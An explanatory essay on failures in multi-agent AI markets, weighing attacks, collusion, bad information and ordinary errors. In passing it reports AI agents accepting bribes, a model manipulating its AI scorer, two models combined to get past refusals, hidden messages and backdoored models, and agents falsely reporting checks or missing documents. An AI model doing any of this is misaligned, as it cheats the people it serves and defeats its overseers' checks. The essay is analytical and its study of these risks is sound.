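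Making agents' conduct public can also backfire. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents contributed to a common pool. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and they could offer the leader payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free riders less if those free riders had offered a bribe, even when the leaders were told to put the group's earnings first. Publishing everyone's contributions, the offers to the leader and the fines had mixed effects, but it significantly reduced the group's earnings when one agent always contributed nothing and offered the leader a minimal bribe. One plausible reason is that the other agents could see cheating go unpunished but could not replace the leader. Disclosure would probably work better where somebody can act on it.

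*Open communication.* Agents that can talk to each other share resources better and can warn each other of attacks, but a compromised agent can use the same channel. In the earlier example of a spreading attack, each compromised agent contacted four others an hour and compromised two on average. Limiting every agent to one contact an hour would cut that average to 0.5, and the attack would die out. But the clinic's agent would then need 20 hours instead of 5 to ask 20 wholesalers for quotes.

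Cutting communication also blocks good influences. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a single cooperative agent could make unmodified agents more cooperative just by talking to them. Baltaji and Varshney cite a study of agent swarms in which open channels let cheating spread but also helped honest agents detect it and organise resistance. For routine trade, forms with fixed fields may be a better compromise, because they reduce the chance that a contact spreads harmful behaviour without reducing the number of contacts.

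*Strict filtering.* A filter that rejects every suspicious listing will reject some honest ones. If wholesalers quote random prices between $8 and $11, the lowest of n quotes averages

$$8 + \frac{3}{n+1} \text{ dollars.}$$

A filter that removes ten of twenty honest sellers raises the price from $8.14 to $8.27, which costs the clinic about $130 a month on 1,000 boxes. If there are only four sellers and the filter removes two, the price rises from $8.60 to $9, which costs $400 a month. The clinic can therefore afford a stricter filter when there are more sellers. Losing information may do more harm than losing sellers. A form with fields only for price, quantity and delivery date blocks hostile instructions, but it also blocks a warning that the manufacturer has recalled a batch.

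Filters for repetition have a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents more for adding text to a shared database if it closely resembles what is already there. The fee would discourage agents from copying ratings, but a second laboratory that confirms the first one's result would also pay it, even though buyers need independent confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes desirable and that the fee would need a measure of value suited to each problem.

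*One secure model for everyone.* Suppose 100 clinics can either all use one model, which attackers break in 1% of years, or split evenly across four models, each of which attackers break in 3% of years. A break affects every clinic that uses the model.

| | One secure model | Four weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics affected per year, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a million, if breaks are independent |

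The single model is safer for the average clinic but much more dangerous for the region's supply of gloves. The advantage of four models shrinks if one attack works on several of them, as attacks often do, or if the models share a mistaken belief.

### Verified identity as a defence against all three

Few defences help against attacks, economic failures and information failures at once. Verified identity comes close to doing so, because many other defences depend on knowing who is behind an agent. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable digital key tied to a legal owner before it may trade.

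| Type of failure | What verified identity makes possible | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One owner can't pose as nine wholesalers, and a ban applies to all of its accounts | A verified wholesaler can still plant a hostile line, or lose control of its agent |
| Economic failure | Fines, deposits, contracts and quotas apply to a known owner | Twenty verified sellers can still hold the price at $9.50 |
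| Information failure | Buyers can count 300 reviews from one owner as one opinion, and signatures lead to a real person or firm | Honest reviewers can still copy each other |

The check has to identify the people who control a company, because someone who can't open nine accounts in their own name may be able to register nine companies and open an account through each.

Revealing agents' identities can worsen some failures. If rivals can see whose price fell, they know whom to punish. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment in which cooperation dropped significantly when agents learned which models their peers ran on. This is a reason to verify who owns an agent without disclosing everything about it.

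The cost of verification also weighs most on small sellers. If checking an owner costs $500 a year, a wholesaler that sells 100,000 boxes pays half a cent a box, while one that sells 1,000 pays 50 cents. Some small sellers will leave or never enter, and the remaining sellers will find it easier to collude. Honest clinics would also lose privacy, because anyone with access to a register linking every order to its owner could see which clinics are short of supplies. Whoever controls the register could also exclude competitors, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of such central infrastructure.

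A marketplace can reduce some of these problems by checking owners' identities itself and showing other traders only a stable pseudonym. Sellers then can't open new accounts to escape a ban, and buyers can still see a seller's record, but competitors don't learn who placed an order. The operator could charge for checks in proportion to sales, so that small sellers pay less. The clinic would still have to trust the operator with its name and purchases.

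## Arguments about which failures should come first

Defences cost money and some conflict with each other, so nobody building a purchasing agent or a marketplace can plan equally for every failure. Researchers disagree about which failures to put first, partly because they classify them differently.

### Where three frameworks start

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that agents have only simplified models of one another, and lists five ways in which this goes wrong:

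- *Accidental steering.* Several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate.
- *Coordination failure.* Agents waste effort competing for the same resource, as scientists do when grant applications eat into their research time.
- *Adversarial optimisation.* An opponent who knows how an agent decides sets up situations in which it decides badly.
- *Input spoofing and filtering.* An opponent feeds the agent false evidence or hides true evidence.
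- *Goal co-option.* An opponent controls the computer that the agent runs on and changes its goal or its output.

The last three involve an opponent, but Manheim's definition of failure applies with or without malice. It does require that the failing agent harm its own interests. The twenty wholesalers who hold the price of gloves at $9.50 benefit at the clinic's expense, so their case fits the definition poorly.

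Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three kinds. *Miscoordination* happens among agents with the same goal, *conflict* among agents with different goals, and *collusion* among agents that cooperate when they shouldn't. They trace these failures to seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that no member has) and security. Although security is only one of the seven factors, a breach can lead to any of the three failures. For example, an attacker who garbles messages between two clinics causes miscoordination, and one who leaks price ceilings to sellers makes collusion easier.

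*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) organises threats around security. Its list of eleven includes swarm attacks and secret collusion, but also social dilemmas and harmful behaviour that emerges without any outside attacker. It puts the 2010 Flash Crash under "cascade attacks" because future agents might trigger such instability on purpose. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) stretches the term "security" further, to cover agents' beliefs and their compliance with ethics and law.

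Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "security" means. If it includes social dilemmas, mistaken beliefs and legal compliance, putting security first excludes hardly anything. All three frameworks also focus on interactions between agents, so they explain little about February's loss, which required only one agent with a badly designed reward. None ranks its categories by the damage they cause. Each priority needs its own argument, with "attacks" meaning only deliberate manipulation by an outsider.

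### Attacks first

The argument for starting with attacks has three premises:

1. An accident strikes at random, while an attacker looks for the spot where the system is weakest.
2. An accident doesn't respond to a new defence, but an attacker tries something else.
3. An attack that works on one agent will often work on every similar agent, at almost no extra cost.

If these premises hold, a low rate of losses so far does not reliably predict future losses. The premise about adaptation has good evidence, since attackers who could adjust their texts beat most of twelve published defences. Attackers can also combine agents that are safe individually. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with a capable model that tended to refuse harmful requests and a weaker one that tended to comply. Each produced vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts. When the experimenters gave each model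 the parts it could do and would not refuse, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

The best objection is that these premises describe a determined attacker, whom most agents may never meet. The worst case also has no natural limit, so planning for it first could use up the whole budget. The clinic that buys only from vetted wholesalers pays an extra $1,000 a month to avoid a loss that averages $300. Even Schroeder de Witt concedes that agents that suspect every teammate of hidden malice may stop cooperating altogether.

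Defenders of the position can answer that attackers become less choosy as AI makes each attempt cheaper. They can also point out that a designer doesn't have to stop every attack. A spending limit is cheap, and it limits losses even from tricks nobody has thought of yet. The argument therefore supports capping the damage from attacks early much more strongly than it supports spending most of the budget on resisting them.

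### Incentives first

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Fewer boats may turn back the next time there is a warning.

Selection can make this worse even if no captain changes their mind. Suppose the ten careless boats earn enough to expand their fleet by 20% a season, while the careful captains earn only enough to stay in business. After twelve seasons, there would be 89 careless boats and still 90 careful ones.

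The story illustrates the premises of the case for putting incentives first. The harm occurs without an attacker, and it recurs on every trip, just as a price of $9.50 costs the clinic money on every order. It can also persist when every agent is perfectly aligned, because each boat may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Bariach and Law conclude that a collection of aligned agents isn't necessarily an aligned collective. They don't think aligning individual agents can wait, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

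The premise about recurrence is the easiest to dispute. In one pricing experiment, the markup almost vanished with five sellers, so a competitive market may have little harm to recur. Incentives also need protecting, because a marketplace's fines can't deter a seller who can forge somebody else's identity.

The reply is that bad incentives can also produce attacks, so the dependence runs in both directions. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents mentioning that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, and never when told that people would. No outsider asked for the manipulation, although the training had supplied the method. As for recurrence, a designer can measure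 the overcharge in a particular market instead of assuming one.

### Information first

A marketplace that catches half of all hostile lines can deter them with a deposit of just over $6,000, as in the earlier example. If it catches only one in ten, the deposit has to be more than $30,000, which many honest wholesalers couldn't afford.

The main premise of the case for addressing bad information first is that the other defences rely on information and fail when it is wrong. Fines are practical only if the evidence is good, reputation systems need honest ratings, and circuit breakers need accurate prices.

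The argument also depends on agents not checking the signals themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs in which agents for different principals worked or bargained together. Each agent had private documents and tools, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the rules of the exchange force a check.

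But the best objection comes from the same runs, where agents often had the right information and didn't use it. A shopping agent noticed that a merchant's story about an 18-day wait contradicted a warehouse list showing stock, and gave up on the purchase anyway. Another agent had private instructions to cover up the source of a security breach. It received proof of the real source and still filed the false one. Better information wouldn't have helped either principal much. It can even do harm, as when visible prices help sellers collude. And a safeguard such as a spending limit needs hardly any information to work.

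Agents in these runs did respect checks that software imposed on them, such as a comparison that rejected a result when the figures didn't match. A designer could therefore start with the few signals that release a payment, trigger a fine or halt trading, and build a compulsory check into each. That would be much less work than improving everything agents read.

### Ordinary error first

An ordinary error is a mistake by an honest agent with a suitable goal, such as ordering 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000. It can involve bad information. People who would address these errors first argue that most agents now work for a single owner on tasks where nobody gains from their failure, yet still fail often. If so, mistakes would account for most current losses.

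Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, supply the best-known evidence. They studied seven popular systems in which several agents share a job, on more than 200 tasks, and found that these systems often did little better than a single agent. Six experts helped to sort the failures into fourteen types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main groups:

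| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | Nobody defined when the job was finished |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | One agent didn't pass on what another needed |
| Checking the result | 21% | The team stopped too early |

(Cemri and colleagues call the middle group "inter-agent misalignment", but it has nothing to do with agents wanting the wrong thing.)

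These figures can't show that errors outweigh attacks, because the tests included no attackers. They also count failures without measuring financial losses, and one leaked password can cost far more money than a failed coding exercise, which may waste only ten minutes. The tests used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so it is reasonable to expect that many of these mistakes have since disappeared.

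Newer work addresses only the point about old models. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents on 2026 models ignore other agents that held the documents they needed, then report those documents as missing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed attempts at tasks such as medical questions and coding. The main problems were bad group decisions and failures to correct mistakes, and many of these began only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Better individual models won't necessarily fix that. Better prompts may not either, since *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the failures Cemri and colleagues found needed deeper changes to how the systems were built.

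A more persuasive reply seems to be that work on ordinary errors also reduces losses from some attacks, because an agent that believes a colleague's honest mistake will also believe a stranger's lie. Even a designer who worries mostly about attackers could therefore sensibly start with ordinary errors.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a purchasing agent buys goods worth $100 at a time from an account that holds $2,000. On 0.01% of purchases an attacker empties the account. On every purchase, sellers charge 5% too much. (All of these numbers are invented.) The average losses per purchase are

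$$0.0001 \times \$2{,}000 = \$0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times \$100 = \$5$$

The overcharge costs 25 times as much as the attacks. The other two kinds of failure could easily cost something in between. If one order in fifty is wrong and costs $50 to fix, errors cost $1 a purchase. If misleading ratings cause the agent, on one purchase in ten, to choose goods worth $20 less than they seemed, that costs $2 a purchase.

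It doesn't take very exotic assumptions to reverse the ranking of attacks and overcharges:

| What changes | Attacks, per purchase | Overcharge, per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.20 | $5.00 |
| Attacks succeed on 0.5% of purchases | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| The account holds $100,000 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Competition cuts the overcharge to 0.1% | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| A limit caps each theft at $200 | $0.02 | $5.00 |

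Attacks cost more than the overcharge once they succeed on more than 0.25% of purchases. If an agent falls for 2% of the hostile texts it meets, one purchase in eight would have to involve such a text to reach that rate. That seems high for a hospital supplier's catalogue, but perhaps not for the open web.

The ranking also depends on whose losses count. An overcharge is mostly a transfer from buyer to seller. In the clinic's March example, the joint loss was only an eighteenth of the overpayment, and at that ratio the $5 would count as a joint loss of about $0.28. But a theft is also a transfer, and its joint loss is whatever thieves spend on attacking and everyone else spends on guarding against them. So a regulator who cares about total welfare can't assume that either problem is larger.

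Suppose a million such agents each make one purchase a week. The overcharges come to $5 million a week. If attacks hit the agents independently, about 100 agents lose their money each week, for a total of $200,000. But if all the agents share one flaw, the same 0.01% could mean that no agent loses money to an attack in 9,999 weeks out of 10,000, and all of them lose $2,000 in the remaining week, for a total of $2 billion.

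The average loss from a mass attack is still $200,000 a week, so a designer who wants to reduce average losses should start with the overcharge. The order changes only if people expect an attack more often than once in 400 weeks (about eight years). A designer who wants to limit the worst case should start with the attack, because a single attack would cost $2 billion, as much as 400 weeks of overcharges.

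For a single clinic, the two patterns of attack are equally bad, since it faces the same small chance of losing $2,000. The difference matters to whoever covers the losses. An insurer with $50 million in reserve could pay for 100 thefts a week out of its premiums, but after a mass attack it could pay only 2.5% of the claims, leaving the clinics to bear the rest.

Attacks and incentives can each cause either sudden disasters or steady losses. The 2010 crash was sudden, though ordinary trading rules mostly caused it, and small frauds can go on for years.

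The larger loss also isn't always the one to address first. The $200 limit removes $0.18 of the $0.20 loss and costs almost nothing. If the clinic has only two suppliers and both charge 5% too much, it may have no way to get the $5 back. It should set the limit today, even though the overcharge is the bigger problem.

### Why incident counts mislead

Data on how common each failure is would settle much of this argument, but logs of reported incidents, the obvious source, undercount overcharging relative to theft. Theft victims can see the missing money on a bank statement and usually have to report it to get it back. An overcharged buyer sees a completed order and would notice a problem only by knowing what the price would have been in a competitive market, which nobody publishes.

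With the invented figures, a million purchases include 100 thefts and a million overcharges. Suppose victims report 90 of the thefts and one overcharged buyer in 10,000 complains. The log then contains 90 reports of theft and 100 of overcharging, so the two problems look similar in size, although the thefts total $200,000 and the overcharges total $5 million.

People can fail to notice when an agent gets them a worse deal. In Anthropic's trial with real goods, volunteers with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Tests of agents can miss such losses too. In contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, 175 ended in a valid agreement, but 73 of these (42%) missed joint gains. In another case, a client and a supplier settled a dispute over an outage for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten checks of the result, but the supplier's agent had given away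 confidential information about the cause, and its conduct scored 4 out of 10.

Some ordinary errors are also more likely to be recorded than others. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 failures in working systems, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. These all show up on the next bill, while a plausible wrong answer does not.

Unreported losses may include successful attacks as well as economic failures, because some attacks are hard to detect. Schroeder de Witt describes agents that hide messages in ordinary sentences and tampered models that behave normally until someone triggers them. Companies also have limited reason to improve the records. Hammond and colleagues expect them to underinvest in tools for reporting incidents, and see a case for government support.

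Different kinds of loss need different measurements. For overcharges, a marketplace could pick 1,000 past purchases at random and collect fresh private quotes for the same goods. If the differences between quotes and prices paid have a standard deviation of $20, the average difference would be accurate to within about $1.25, which is precise enough to detect a $5 overcharge. The same sample would be useless for attacks, because it would contain a theft only about one time in ten. To measure attacks, a designer needs complete records of losses and testers who deliberately attack the system.

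### Who pays when an attack succeeds

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives explain insecurity at least as much as technical weaknesses do. Computer scientists had treated it as a technical problem that better encryption and access controls would solve. Anderson later wrote in *The Threat* that things go wrong when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

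Cash machines are the classic case. According to the *Economics and Security Resource Page*, banks suffered less fraud in countries where customers had strong rights. One might have expected the opposite, since those banks had to take their customers' complaints seriously. But because they couldn't brush complaints aside, they took more care. (Countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive and not proof.)

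The same applies to purchasing agents. A developer might sell its agent to 1,000 clinics that each lose an average of $3,600 a year to hostile listings. By spending $500,000 a year, the developer could halve those losses and save the clinics $1.8 million. It has no direct reason to do so if it bears none of the losses, but it would save money if it had to cover more than about 28% of them.

The clinics could buy a safer agent if they were able to recognise one. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore extend the argument to systems whose machines belong to owners with different interests. Most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers don't get paid for providing it, according to passages reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). Certificates don't always help. Under some evaluation schemes, approved products were less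 secure than products picked at random.

Making the right party pay is harder with agents than with cash machines. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither might be liable, and courts have decided few cases. When several agents contribute to a loss, someone also has to divide the responsibility. One existing answer is joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the full amount from any responsible party.

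Anderson's argument brings the first two positions closer together, because an attack can be the immediate cause of a loss while a bad incentive explains why the system was left vulnerable. But the argument doesn't show that fixing incentives is enough, since liability gives a developer a reason to buy a good defence but can't guarantee that one exists.

### What each designer can act on

Much of the dispute over which failures should come first is easier to settle once it is clear who is asking. An agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, a marketplace and a regulator control different things, and each would rather not look for certain losses.

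| Designer | Reasonable first priority | What it has little reason to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Attacks that work on every copy of its agent | Losses that customers don't notice |
| Deployer, such as the clinic | Spending limits and ordinary errors | Harm that its agent does to others |
| Marketplace operator | Fake identities and unreliable records | High prices that raise its commission |
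| Regulator | Collusion and flaws that many agents share | Losses that stay inside one firm |

A *developer* with a million agents in use faces the $2 billion week. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can correct a bad reward for all its customers at once. But it can't easily find out alone how its agents behave with a competitor's. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers test their agents together, but expect commercial secrecy to make this difficult.

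Ordinary errors belong near the top of the clinic's list of failures to address, because it pays for them itself and can fix many of them without anybody's permission. Although it can't retrain models or break up a cartel, it can limit what its agent spends, give the agent clear instructions, check unusual orders and ask for a few quotes through other channels.

The operator of a *marketplace* is best placed to detect collusion because it sees every seller's prices, but it may also profit from that collusion. Suppose it takes a 5% commission. If the clinic buys 1,000 boxes at $8, the operator earns $400. If collusion raises the price to $9.50 and the clinic buys 900 boxes, the operator earns $427.50. The operator therefore gains unless high prices drive buyers to another marketplace. Fake accounts, by contrast, scare off customers, so the operator loses money.

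That leaves collusion to the *regulator*, which can demand the operator's price records. It can also decide who bears a loss and require companies to document which models and tools their agents depend on. Without that documentation, nobody knows whether a million agents share a flaw. The regulator is slow, though, especially when the agents, their owners and the marketplace are in different countries.

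Some losses may fall outside all four. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A clinic's agent on one platform could then lose money to a seller's agent on another without either agent breaking its platform's rules. Baronchelli would rather divide the power to govern agents among several institutions, as existing markets do, and asks whether a person harmed in this way can reach anyone with the authority to put it right.
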